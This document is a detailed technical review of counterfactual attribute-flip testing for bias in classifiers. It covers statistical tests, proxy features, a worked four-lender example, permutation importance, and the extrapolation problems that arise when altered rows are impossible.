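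Some designs make an imbalance between the two directions impossible. Yashwant and colleagues apply McNemar's test to candidates who enter and leave the top ten, but both rankings contain the same candidates, and each top ten has ten places. Whenever one candidate leaves, another enters, so the counts in the two directions are always equal and the test can never find a difference.

In a large dataset, by contrast, a significant result can reflect a trivial effect. When Joshi recorded Black people as white, 27 logistic regression predictions improved and 14 worsened. That difference of 13 is less than 0.1% of the 14,801 people tested, but it is borderline significant. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.060. The mid-p version, which Joshi used and which Fagerland and colleagues recommend because the exact test is too cautious, gives about 0.044. Joshi's table has 0.0516, which doesn't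 match his own formula. Whichever p-value is used, the size of the net flip rate is more informative than whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level.

### Where chance comes in

Most conventional classifiers are deterministic once trained, so their flip counts for a fixed table are exact. A p-value is meaningful here only if the people in the table are a sample from a larger population. It is then the probability of drawing a sample at least this unbalanced if flips in the two directions were equally common in that population.

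If a model can give different answers to the same input, some flips happen by chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that when one run under each condition produces a yes-or-no action, the expected flip rate for a case is the noise level plus δ². The noise level is how often repeated identical runs disagree, averaged over the two conditions, and δ is the change in the probability of the action between them. A change of 0.10 in that probability adds only 0.01 to the expected flip rate, so a flip rate close to the noise level doesn't rule out reliance on the attribute.

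Training is another source of chance variation in a flip rate. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) distinguishes variation in the test rows from variation in the training rows and from randomness in the learning algorithm, such as a neural network's random starting weights. He notes that McNemar's test does not directly measure variation from training. He was comparing the errors of two classifiers, but the same limit applies when a flip test compares one classifier's outputs on two versions of a row.

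Joshi's logistic regression suggests how much this can matter. He used 250-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into 250 parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other 249. The flip counts therefore come from 250 slightly different models, any two of which share more than 99% of their training rows. In a single logistic regression without interaction terms, changing race from white to Black moves everyone's log-odds in the same direction, so all the flips must go the same way. Yet 13 white people's predictions improved and 15 worsened, probably because the weight on race was close to zero and changed sign between models. An auditor who tested only one of these models could have found a slight preference for either race.

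Larger differences between equally accurate models are well documented. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that models retrained on different samples of COMPAS have roughly similar overall error rates but widely varying subgroup error rates. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, six training runs differed only in their random seed. For the group with the worst results, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error calculated from a single run. Both studies measure errors rather than flips. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures reliance itself. It considers a class of models that predict COMPAS scores almost equally well and calculates the most and least that any of them relies on race and sex.

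Whether this spread matters depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to know how one deployed model treats applicants should test that model, and its flip rate is valid even if a retrained version would have a different one. A claim about a method, such as that random forests rely on race less than gradient boosting does, requires a range of flip rates from many retrained models, as does a claim about software that the vendor retrains every month. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a related measure for individuals called self-consistency, which is how stable a person's prediction is across models trained by the same procedure on samples of equal size.

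### A hiring audit with 8% flips

Knowing the direction of the flips almost entirely changes how to interpret a recent audit. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained a logistic regression on Adult as a stand-in for hiring software and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the candidate. His audit tool resets sex, race and an indicator for being 40 or older together to a "privileged" value, then scores the candidate again. This is broader than flipping a single attribute, and it cannot change the prediction for someone who already has all three privileged values.

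Of 14,653 test decisions, 8.0% flipped when the candidate's attributes were reset to the privileged values. Only 0.90% were "harmed" decisions, in which the model rejected a candidate it would have advanced after the reset. In the remaining 7.1%, the model advanced a candidate it would have rejected after the reset. Because the model advanced only 12.8% of candidates, these make up more than half of its favourable decisions.

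Age probably explains why so many people lost a favourable decision when they were given privileged values. People over 40 in Adult tend to earn more, so recording them as younger lowers their predicted income. The group averages fit this explanation, because men's recorded scores were 7.49 points (out of 100) higher than their scores after the reset, even though the reset did not change their sex. Reading the 8.0% as the share of candidates whom the model had disadvantaged would overstate the harm about ninefold.

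The direction of the flips also affects how correcting them changes the share of candidates who advance. When Barach changed every flipped decision to its outcome after the reset, the ratio of women's to men's advancement rates rose from 0.078 to 0.449. By his figures, 7.1% of all candidates would change from advancing to rejected and 0.9% from rejected to advancing, so the overall share advancing would fall from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

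In COMPAS, where Barach reset only race, 2.7% of decisions flipped and 2.65% were harmed. These are probably the same count, rounded differently, since all the flips should go in the same direction when a single attribute is reset in a logistic regression.

Barach also reports how well his tool detects biased decisions, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen biased decision above a randomly chosen unbiased one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Its AUC is 0.963 on Adult and 1.000 on COMPAS. But Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips, and the tool ranks decisions by how far the score moved, so the definition and the ranking both depend on the same two scores. The AUC therefore measures how closely large score changes coincide with flips, without independent evidence about which decisions were unfair.

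If the cut-off is 0.50, the perfect result on COMPAS follows mathematically. The reset shifts every Black defendant's log-odds by the same amount, and a fixed shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it moves that probability across 0.50. The people whose decisions flip are therefore the people whose scores change most.

On Adult, ranking decisions by their closeness to the cut-off achieves an AUC of 0.883, so the cut-off effect explains much of the apparent detection. Barach's comparison with an earlier version of his method, which ranked decisions by the share of the model's reasons that came from protected attributes, is more useful. The earlier version's AUC was 0.265, worse than chance. A candidate far below the cut-off can have a high share but no prospect of a different outcome. Barach concludes that an audit should measure influence relative to the decision boundary. That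 is sensible for finding people who may deserve a new decision, but it would miss reliance that starts to affect outcomes only when the employer moves the cut-off.

Barach presents the ranking as a way to save reviewers' time, since the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes include 55% of the harmed candidates. But an auditor who has both scores for every candidate already knows which decisions flipped and in which direction, and could find all the harmed candidates by reviewing only their decisions, which are 0.90% of the total.

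## How correlated features hide a model's reliance

Almost all the flip rates so far come from models that take the sensitive attribute as an input. Many organisations remove that column before training. The flip rate of such an "unaware" model is exactly zero because the model receives the same inputs in both runs. The test therefore cannot show whether the model treats groups differently through proxies.

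### Models without the attribute

Removing an attribute's column often doesn't stop a model from relying on the attribute, because other columns contain the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this redundant encoding and gives the examples of a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which reveals it through a combination of features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on lending, distinguishes simple proxies, which are single columns, from complex proxies, which are sets of columns. Checking one column at a time can miss a complex proxy, because no single column in the set needs to be strongly correlated with the attribute.

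Amazon's same-day delivery service is a well-documented case. In April 2016, two Bloomberg reporters compared the ZIP codes where Amazon Prime members could get same-day delivery with census data on race. They copied the list of ZIP codes from the source code of Amazon's web page and calculated how far the delivery areas overlapped with census areas (Knight Lab, *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access*, 2016). In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service, according to the Bloomberg analysis that MIT Technology Review (2016) quotes. In Boston, the service covered the ZIP codes on every side of Roxbury but not Roxbury itself, where about 59% of residents were black and 15% were white (Fortune, 2016).

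*Is Amazon Prime Too White?* (Brueck, 2016) quotes Amazon as saying that its choice of where to offer same-day delivery depended on distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime members and whether carriers could deliver until 9 p.m. every day. Race is not on the list, and GeekWire noted that Bloomberg had no evidence that Amazon used it. If Amazon did not use race, changing the recorded race of a neighbourhood would not have changed any decision. But the number of Prime members could act as a proxy for race if fewer people in black neighbourhoods had joined. Differences in income do not fully explain which areas were excluded, since Brueck reports that some had household incomes as high as those of areas with the service. Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016) reported that Amazon said it would extend the service to every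 ZIP code in the 27 cities about two weeks after the investigation appeared.

Galhotra and colleagues argue that Themis could have detected the problem before the launch. Its causal discrimination score for race would have been zero, so only its group measurement could have detected the problem, and only if it was run on real ZIP codes with data on race attached.

### Four lenders

An invented example shows how far flip rates and group gaps can diverge. Applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A = 0 and A = 1. A proxy Z equals A for 90% of the applicants in each group. Each applicant has a merit score x, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of both A and Z. Any gap between the groups therefore comes from how a lender uses A and Z. Each of four lenders approves an applicant when x reaches a cut-off.

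| Lender | Cut-off for x | Approved, A = 0 | Approved, A = 1 | Group gap | Flip rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.2A | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.2Z | 48% | 32% | 16 points | 0% |
| 3 | 0.5 + 0.1A + 0.1Z | 49% | 31% | 18 points | 10% |
| 4 | 0.5 + 0.2Z − 0.2A | 48% | 52% | 4 points, in favour of A = 1 | 20% |

Because x is uniform, a cut-off of 0.5 approves 50% of applicants and a cut-off of 0.7 approves 30%. Moving a cut-off by 0.1 changes the decision for 10% of applicants.

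Lender 1 uses the attribute directly. Its cut-off is 0.5 for the group A = 0 and 0.7 for the group A = 1, which gives a gap of 20 points. Flipping A moves each applicant's cut-off by 0.2, so the decision changes for the 20% of applicants with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

Lender 2 uses only the proxy, so flipping A changes none of its decisions. In the group A = 0, 90% of people have Z = 0 and a cut-off of 0.5, while the other 10% have Z = 1 and a cut-off of 0.7. The group's approval rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48%. In the group A = 1, the proportions are reversed, and the rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 30% = 32%.

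Lender 3 splits the same total weight between the two columns. The cut-off is 0.5 if A and Z are both 0, 0.6 if they differ and 0.7 if both are 1. The approval rate is 49% for applicants with A = 0 (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 40%) and 31% for those with A = 1 (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 40%). Flipping A moves the cut-off by 0.1, so 10% of decisions change.

Lender 4 raises the cut-off by 0.2 for applicants with the proxy (Z = 1) and lowers it by 0.2 for applicants with the attribute (A = 1). For the 90% of the group A = 1 who have Z = 1, the two adjustments cancel and the cut-off is 0.5. The other 10% have a cut-off of 0.3, so the group's approval rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%. The group A = 0 gets no reduction, and its approval rate is 48%, as with Lender 2. Flipping A moves the cut-off by 0.2 and changes 20% of decisions.

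A classifier can therefore have a low flip rate and a large group gap, or a high flip rate and a small gap. Lender 2 has a gap of 16 points and no flips, while Lender 4 has the smallest gap but ties with Lender 1 for the highest flip rate. An auditor who only flipped A would rank Lender 2 best and Lenders 1 and 4 joint worst, while one who only measured gaps would rank Lender 4 best by a wide margin. Counting the direction of the flips separates Lender 1, whose flips all favour A = 0, from Lender 4, whose flips all favour A = 1, but it does not help with Lender 2, which has no flips to count.

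The difference between the two measures comes entirely from the correlation between A and Z. If Z were equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both groups, the gaps would be 20, 0, 10 and 20 points, the same as the flip rates. Lender 2 does not contradict the proof by Galhotra and colleagues that the group gap cannot exceed the causal discrimination score, because their proof removes the correlation by giving every combination of column values equal weight, while real applicants are not spread evenly across those combinations.

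### Why equally accurate models have different flip rates

Lenders 1, 2 and 3 have flip rates of 20%, 0% and 10%, yet they make almost the same decisions. Lenders 1 and 2 disagree only when an applicant's Z differs from A (10% of applicants) and x is between 0.5 and 0.7 (20% of those), so they disagree on 2% of all applicants. Lender 3 disagrees with each of the others on 1% of applicants. If Z equalled A for everyone, all three lenders would make the same decision about every real applicant, but their flip rates would still be 20%, 0% and 10%.

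A training procedure looks for rules that fit the data, and these three rules fit almost equally well. The data determine that the weights on A and Z should add up to about 0.2, but they say little about how to divide it. The division then depends on details of the procedure:

- Many procedures penalise large weights by adding up their squares. One weight of 0.2 costs 0.04, while two weights of 0.1 cost only 0.02, so training tends to spread the weight evenly, as in Lender 3.
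- If the penalty adds up the sizes of the weights instead, both solutions cost 0.2, and small accidents in the training sample can decide which column gets the weight.
- A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time. It takes whichever of the two separates the training labels slightly better, after which splitting on the other adds almost nothing. Another sample could reverse the choice.

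Near-duplicates can also make reliance look more important to real decisions than it is. If Z equalled A for everyone, Lender 4's two adjustments would always cancel. Every real applicant would have a cut-off of 0.5 and the group gap would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 20%.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove a general version of this result. If a proxy reveals the attribute with certainty, at least for some kinds of people, then there are two decision rules that agree about every real person, although flipping the attribute changes a decision under only one of them. The rules differ only on combinations of values that the flip produces and no real person has.

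Sonna and Grastien therefore extend the definition of a biased decision. They look for a minimal set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, and they also count the decision as biased if the set omits the sensitive attribute but applies to only one group. In their example from German Credit, all applicants who are single and want a car loan are men. A model approves one of these men for reasons that include being single and buying a car, so those reasons can apply only to men. The dataset does not reliably record sex, so the example is weak evidence about borrowers, but the theorem does not depend on it.

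Models that fit the same real data about equally well can differ even in the direction of an attribute's effect. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) fitted models with seven features to COMPAS scores and examined all those within 2% of the lowest loss, a measure of prediction error. In a comparison of two defendants, the best-fitting model attributed part of the difference in their scores to the higher-scoring defendant being Black. In other models in the set, race contributed in the opposite direction, while being 22 years old raised the score in all of them. Correlated columns are one possible reason for the difference on race. These models are stand-ins for COMPAS, a commercial tool, so the differences between them do not show which kind of model COMPAS itself is.

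*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) recommends using a model that does not rely on race or gender if there is one among the nearly best models, even though it may be slightly less accurate. This reduces the flip rate to zero, but the chosen model may resemble Lender 2. Replacing Lender 1 with Lender 2 changes 2% of decisions and narrows the gap from 20 points to 16. A developer who wants to reduce the gap has to make it a criterion when choosing the model.

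*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* calculates how much reliance on a column can vary among almost equally accurate models in a class. If the lowest reliance in this range is high, no good model in the class can do without the column. If the highest is low, the developer can drop the column with little loss of accuracy. The range is likely to be wide for near-duplicate columns, since a good model can use either column or both.

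### Flipping columns together

A tester who suspects that training has shifted a model's reliance to a proxy can flip both columns at once. This tests whether decisions depend on the pair, regardless of how the weight is divided between them. For the four lenders, flipping A and Z together changes 20%, 20%, 18% and 4% of decisions, respectively.

The joint flip reveals Lender 2's use of the proxy, as the share of decisions that change rises from 0% to 20%. For Lender 3, the cut-off moves by 0.2 for the 90% of applicants whose A and Z agree, which changes 20% of their decisions. It stays at 0.6 for the rest, so 0.9 × 20% = 18% of all decisions change. For Lender 4, the joint flip changes nothing for the 90% whose A and Z agree. For the other 10%, the cut-off moves between 0.3 and 0.7, which changes 40% of their decisions, or 4% of all decisions.

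The joint flip thus hides most of Lender 4's reliance on A, which the single flip measured at 20%. Galhotra and colleagues describe a similar weakness in FairML, an auditing tool that changes correlated columns together. They say FairML can hide some discrimination, although the discrimination it finds is more likely to occur in practice. A tester should therefore report both the single flip and the joint flip.

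Themis would give Lender 4 a score of 40% for the pair A and Z, ten times the result of flipping both columns together, because it also counts changes to one column alone. The 40% is the range of the cut-off, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7 over the four combinations of A and Z.

Real proxies are harder to flip than Z. A ZIP code or an occupation has no opposite value, so the tester has to choose a replacement, for instance from a causal model or a comparable person in the other group. The tester also has to decide which columns belong in the set. If the set includes weekly hours, the result includes the ordinary effect of working longer on predicted income and no longer measures reliance on sex.

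### Dropping the column and retraining

Another common check is to remove the attribute, retrain the model and compare the accuracy of the two versions. This tests whether the attribute contains useful information that the other columns lack. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* calls the result "algorithm reliance", because the same training algorithm produced both models. The comparison does not measure how much either model relies on the attribute.

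Suppose a bank trains a model to reproduce Lender 1's past decisions. If the model has access to A, it can learn Lender 1's rule and be right every time. When it is retrained without A, the most accurate rule it can learn is Lender 2's, which is right 98% of the time. Of the applicants with Z = 0, 90% belong to the group A = 0, so approval is the best guess for those with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

Flipping A would change 20% of the first model's decisions, but an analyst might conclude from the loss of two percentage points that the model hardly used A. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also criticizes drop-and-retrain measures because performance does not change if correlated columns remain. It would be another mistake to treat the retrained model as the remedy, because its flip rate is zero but four-fifths of the original gap remains.

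The reverse comparison is more informative about proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes putting the attribute back into a regression and checking whether the weight on a suspected proxy changes. In the bank's case, the weight on Z would fall from 0.2 to zero once A was available, which is direct evidence that Z had been standing in for A. According to the paper, draft rules for insurers that Colorado published in 2023 contain the same idea. The paper contrasts this check with predicting the attribute from the other columns, which shows only that a model could use them as a proxy, because Z predicts A equally well whether or not a lender uses Z.

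### Auditing through a separate attribute classifier

Measuring a group gap or a change in weights requires data on the attribute, and many organisations do not collect it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites British government work that identified the lack of reliable demographic data as a major barrier to detecting bias and considered inferring attributes as a solution.

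Inferred attributes can distort the measured gap. If an auditor of the four lenders used Z as a guess at A, the guess would be right for 90% of applicants. Yet Lender 1's gap would appear to be 16 points instead of 20, and Lender 2's 20 instead of 16. Lender 4 would appear to favour the group A = 0 by 4 points, when it favours A = 1 by 4. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves more generally that fairness with respect to a predicted attribute does not imply fairness with respect to the true one.

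Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning*, use an attribute classifier differently. Their audit builds on counterfactual explanations and has four steps:

1. Train the decision model without the sensitive columns.
2. Train a second classifier on the same columns to predict the sensitive attribute, such as sex. This still requires some records in which the attribute is known.
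3. For each person the decision model refuses, generate up to 100 altered rows that it approves.
4. Use the second classifier to predict the sex of each altered row, and calculate the share that it assigns to the other sex.

"Counterfactual flips", or CFlips, is the share of altered rows for which the second classifier's predicted sex changes. Every altered row changes the decision by design, so CFlips differs from the flip rate in an attribute flip test, which measures how often the decision changes. The audit leaves out people whose sex the second classifier gets wrong before their rows are altered.

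In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues extended the experiments to ten decision models, three of them designed to reduce bias. On Adult without the sex and marital status columns, the share for women was between 77% and 81% in the seven standard models, compared with 7% to 10% for men. A genetic algorithm generated these altered rows by repeatedly modifying candidates and keeping the better ones. The team also tested a version of Adult without any column strongly correlated with a sensitive attribute, and the shares for XGBoost, a gradient boosting model, were still 80% for women and 11% for men. Flipping the sensitive attribute would have changed none of these models' predictions.

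In the Adult test data, men make up 954 of the 1,121 people who earn more than $50,000, or 85%. Any accurate model will tend to approve rows that resemble high earners, and most of those will also resemble men. This weakens the evidence for Cornacchia and colleagues' conclusion that women have to take on male characteristics to get a favourable decision, which they treat as a sign of bias. To identify proxies, they measured which column changes went with a rise in the predicted probability of being male. In one neural network, the strongest proxies were weekly hours and years of education, which are also ordinary predictors of income. Finding such columns through the audit doesn't establish whether using them is justified.

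The result also depends on how the altered rows are made. Suppose Lender 2 refuses an applicant with A = 1, Z = 1 and x = 0.6. Changing Z to 0 would get the applicant approved, and a second classifier that predicts A from Z would assign the altered row to the other group. Raising x to 0.7 would also get the applicant approved, but the predicted group would stay the same. The share for this applicant could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on which changes the generator makes.

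This happens in the published results too. For logistic regression on the reduced Adult data, the genetic algorithm gave shares of 57% for women and 17% for men. Picking similar real records that the model classified favorably instead gave 20% for women and 28% for men, reversing the difference between the sexes.

The second classifier is another source of error. On the fuller version of Adult, it predicted sex well, with an AUC of about 0.94, and replacing it with another type of classifier changed the difference between women and men by less than two percentage points in the standard models. On German Credit, the version used for the main results was 69% accurate, no better than always guessing "male", because 69 of the 100 test records are coded as men. In the earlier experiments on that dataset, the figures for women came from only one or two refused applicants in each of four models,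 and the other two models had none. Cornacchia and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets weaken the second classifier and that its accuracy is crucial.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) trains a second classifier to predict the attribute from explanations of the model's decisions, such as how much each column contributed to each score. This test doesn't require generating rows. The thesis takes better-than-chance accuracy as proof that the model treats the groups differently. But a lending model that used only income could fail this test wherever incomes differ between the groups, so an auditor would still have to judge whether income is a legitimate basis for the loan.

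## What goes wrong when the altered row could not exist

Changing a married man's recorded sex from "male" to "female" leaves "husband" in the relationship column. The classifier still returns a score for this row, 0.49 in the worked example, but no data support it. Training fits the model's outputs to the labels of the training rows, so if none of those rows combines "female" with "husband", any score for the combination fits them equally well. The model is extrapolating, or predicting outside the range of its training data, and its score depends on how it carries over patterns from male husbands and from women with other relationships.

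A changed prediction for such a row is ambiguous. The model may have learned to score women lower than otherwise similar men. If so, changing sex from male to female should also lower scores for unmarried people, a group in which the data include both sexes. Alternatively, the low score may be an artifact of extrapolation, because the data contain hardly any records similar to the altered row.

### How a forest comes to depend on an irrelevant column

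Research on a related measure, permutation importance, explains how such accidents arise. Leo Breiman introduced the measure in 2001 for random forests. An analyst shuffles one column of a table, so that each row gets another row's value at random, runs the model without retraining it, and records how much its errors grow:

importance of column j = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with column j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

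Here yᵢ is the true outcome for row i, f is the model, and L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. Unlike a flip test, shuffling requires labels, but both methods change one column and leave the others unchanged.

Hooker and Mentch argued in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019, revised and retitled in 2021) that measuring a column's importance by shuffling it is misleading when columns are correlated. If a table records both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They extended the criticism to plots that show how the prediction for one row changes as a single column varies. An attribute flip gives two points on such a plot, so the criticism applies directly to flip tests.

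In Hooker and Mentch's simplest simulation, an outcome y equals x1 plus a little noise. A second column, x2, has no effect on y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Both columns run from 0 to 1, so nearly all the points lie close to the diagonal where x1 and x2 are equal. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on 200 such points and repeated this 100 times. Near the real points, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x1. In the two empty corners, where one column is high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x2.

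This happens because each tree divides the square of possible values into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each. Suppose a row has x1 and x2 both at 0.9, and x2 is changed to 0.1. The right prediction is still 0.9. But there are almost no training points near the altered row, so the rectangle that covers it has to extend to points further away. If it extends upwards, it takes in points with high values of both columns, and the tree predicts about 0.9. If it extends sideways, it takes in points with low values of both, and the tree predicts about 0.1. Hooker and Mentch found both kinds of tree in their forests. If one tree in four were of the second kind, the forest would predict 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and changing x2 would seem to lower the prediction by 0.2.

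A rectangle can stretch sideways only if the tree has split on x2. Such splits are common because x2 predicts the outcome nearly as well as x1 along the diagonal, and because forests usually consider only a random subset of the columns at each split.

A linear model has no rectangles. It gives each column one weight and applies it everywhere, so if the weight on x2 is close to zero among the real points, it is also close to zero in the empty corners. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of a column depends only on its own weight and spread:

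2β̂ⱼ² × Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

Here β̂ⱼ is the fitted weight and x̄ⱼ the column's average. In a larger simulation with ten columns and 2,000 rows, they gave five columns the same true weight and made two of them correlated. Forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a column with a larger weight, while linear models kept the correct order. By the same logic, a logistic regression without interaction terms uses the same weight on sex for husbands as for everyone else, so the records of unmarried people help determine its score for a female husband.

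Linear models do not avoid the problem completely, because correlation also makes their weights harder to estimate. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, show that a linear model's permutation importance for an irrelevant but correlated column does not shrink to zero as the test data grow. Training gives the column a small weight by mistake, and adding test rows does not change that weight.

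Neural networks extrapolate differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the simple two-column data, predictions varied much more between networks away from the diagonal than close to it. Two networks that make the same predictions for every real applicant may therefore make different predictions for a female husband, and retraining could create or remove a flip for that row.

In the larger simulation, adding data eliminated the exaggeration when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was 0.9. If a combination never occurs, a larger table from the same source will still contain no examples of it.

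### Shuffling within realistic limits

Conditional permutation importance avoids regions with no data by giving each row only values that are realistic for it. In the version that Chamma and colleagues describe, an analyst trains a second model to predict the column from all the others. The analyst then shuffles only the residuals, the part of each value that this model cannot predict, and adds them back to the predictions, so the new values keep their usual relationship to the other columns.

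The price is that the measure understates reliance on correlated columns. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, work this out for a linear model in which two standardised columns have the correlation ρ. For a column with weight β, the two versions give:

ordinary permutation: 2β²

conditional permutation: 2β²(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, conditional permutation gives only 19% of the score from ordinary permutation, and the score falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1. At 0.9, a column with a weight of 1 would score 0.38, while an uncorrelated column with half the weight would score 0.50, even though a one-unit change in the first column moves the prediction twice as far.

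The conditional version would hardly test a model's reliance on sex for married men. The relationship "husband" predicts "male" with near certainty, so shuffling would almost never change a husband's recorded sex. A model that lowered every woman's score by a fixed amount would appear not to use sex in those rows.

Hooker and Mentch knew of this effect and still preferred the conditional version, whereas Zhu and Apley consider understatement as serious a fault as extrapolation. The two versions suit different purposes. Chamma and colleagues want to know whether a medical measurement is worth collecting when doctors already have the others, and a measurement that the others predict well adds little. But if an auditor wants to know whether a model relies on sex, conditional permutation is a poor way to find out, for the same reason that dropping the column and retraining is. Hooker and Mentch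 show that for linear models, conditional permutation and retraining without the column measure essentially the same quantity.

This also complicates their real-data example, which predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled the column and retrained the model. They treat the high rank as misleading. But the retrained model can use the month in place of temperature, so the low rank is weak evidence of how much the original forest relied on temperature.

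Zhu and Apley propose a third way, based on accumulated local effects. It divides a column's range into short intervals, moves each real row only from one end of its interval to the other, and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction. No row moves far from real data, and in the linear example the measure depends on the column's weight and not on the correlation. This would suit an attribute such as age, but sex has no intermediate values, so the shortest step is the flip itself. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) offer three other restricted methods in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. None of these ways to avoid extrapolation removes the difficulty for a two-valued attribute that another column almost determines.

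### What changes when "husband" becomes "wife"

When flipping sex would turn a husband into a female husband, an auditor can avoid the impossible row by changing the relationship column too. In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) measured how often such adjustments change the test's result for a row. Their tool lets a user flip a sensitive attribute, adjust other columns by hand and see the model's decision. They randomly picked 100 generated test cases for a model that predicts income from the Adult dataset, and judged by hand which related columns needed to change with sex. They counted a false positive when only the plain flip changed the decision, and a false negative when only the adjusted row changed it.

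The false positive rate was 20.4% and the false negative rate 27.5%. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of cases:

| | Adjusted row changes the decision | Adjusted row does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flip changes the decision | 37 | 10 |
| Plain flip does not | 14 | 39 |

The plain test reports 47 flips and the adjusted test 51, but their results differ for 24 of the 100 cases. The totals are close because the errors in one direction nearly offset those in the other. An auditor who wants only an overall rate might never notice the problem, but one who wants to identify the people affected would often pick the wrong ones. Each error rate is based on about 50 cases, so both are uncertain by 11 or 12 percentage points. Nearly half of the cases flipped, far more than in most tests on real records, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary sample of applicants.

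One of the false positives involved a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship was listed as "husband". The model predicted an income above $50,000. Changing only his sex reversed the prediction, and also changing "husband" to "wife" restored it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the plain flip was a false alarm, which assumes that the adjusted row is the right comparison. But the model may lower the score for "female" and raise it by a similar amount for "wife", much as Lender 4's two adjustments offset each other. In that case the model does rely on sex, and an unmarried woman's score would be lowered without the offsetting increase.

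Yu and colleagues also asked 17 students to adjust a row by hand. Each student started with a man who had a favourable prediction, changed his sex to "female" and then altered up to seven columns to try to create a believable woman who would get an unfavourable prediction. Nine succeeded, with between two and seven changes. In all 12 reviews of these rows, fellow students accepted the row as possible in the real world, but in six they objected that it was too far from the original, for instance because the education level had changed. Participants disagreed about whether a separated person could still count as a husband or wife.

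The students were looking for a reversal, so their nine successes are little evidence of how often the model discriminates. The disagreements are more informative because they show that "the same person, but female" has no agreed meaning, even in a table with about a dozen columns. Most of the students also tried changing race to Black, which would make it impossible to attribute the reversal to sex.

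### Repair by rule

Written rules, such as the one in *Fairness Invariants* that changes "husband" to "wife", make these adjustments consistent across rows. The rules take little effort to apply, and anyone can inspect them. Akash and colleagues allow an adjustment only where the change of attribute requires it.

It is hard to decide which other values must change when sex is flipped. A husband is male by definition in these data, so changing his sex but not his "husband" value produces a contradiction. Occupation, however, is only correlated with sex. A rule that turned male mechanics into female secretaries would build a stereotype into the test, but a rule that leaves occupation alone allows some very rare rows. Rules therefore work best for fixing contradictions, and they leave rows that are only improbable unchanged.

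Repairing the row also turns the test into a joint flip of sex and relationship, like that of A and Z, so the test no longer isolates reliance on the sex column. The model may have learned something about wives that has little to do with their sex, which would also affect the result.

In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash and colleagues acknowledge that changing protected attributes can produce unrealistic people. They use rules of thumb to exclude some of them and suggest that generative models could improve realism. In *Fairness Invariants*, the same group notes that nobody can verify that a counterfactual is valid for a black-box program. One of their three methods for explaining flips therefore trains only on the base rows, which are real, and uses the altered rows only to label each base row as fair or unfair.

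Companies may not adopt even simple rules. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company, including data scientists, testers, programmers and designers. The interviewees' teams tested for bias with improvised methods, such as altering the shirts and hand positions in images or generating extra data for groups with too few examples. Interviewees complained that they lacked suitable tools and clear metrics, and one said that pressure for quick results had "impaired the critical analysis of the bias".

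The warning that changing a sensitive attribute can create unrealistic tests and false positives comes from the academic literature that de Souza Santos and colleagues review, not from their interviewees. The interviewees' four projects covered sign language, energy, education and face recognition, so the interviews are indirect evidence about audits of tabular data. They suggest that a check is more likely to be adopted if it takes an afternoon than if it requires training another model for every dataset.

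### The case for testing impossible rows anyway

The criticism of extrapolation has less force when the analyst knows the true function. Zhu and Apley point out that ordinary permutation then gives the right answer, because a known function gives correct values everywhere. Researchers who study variable importance usually have to estimate that function, since they often want to learn which columns matter to the outcome in the world. A flip test examines the classifier itself, which the tester can run on any row, so the score of 0.49 for a female husband is exactly what the classifier computes.

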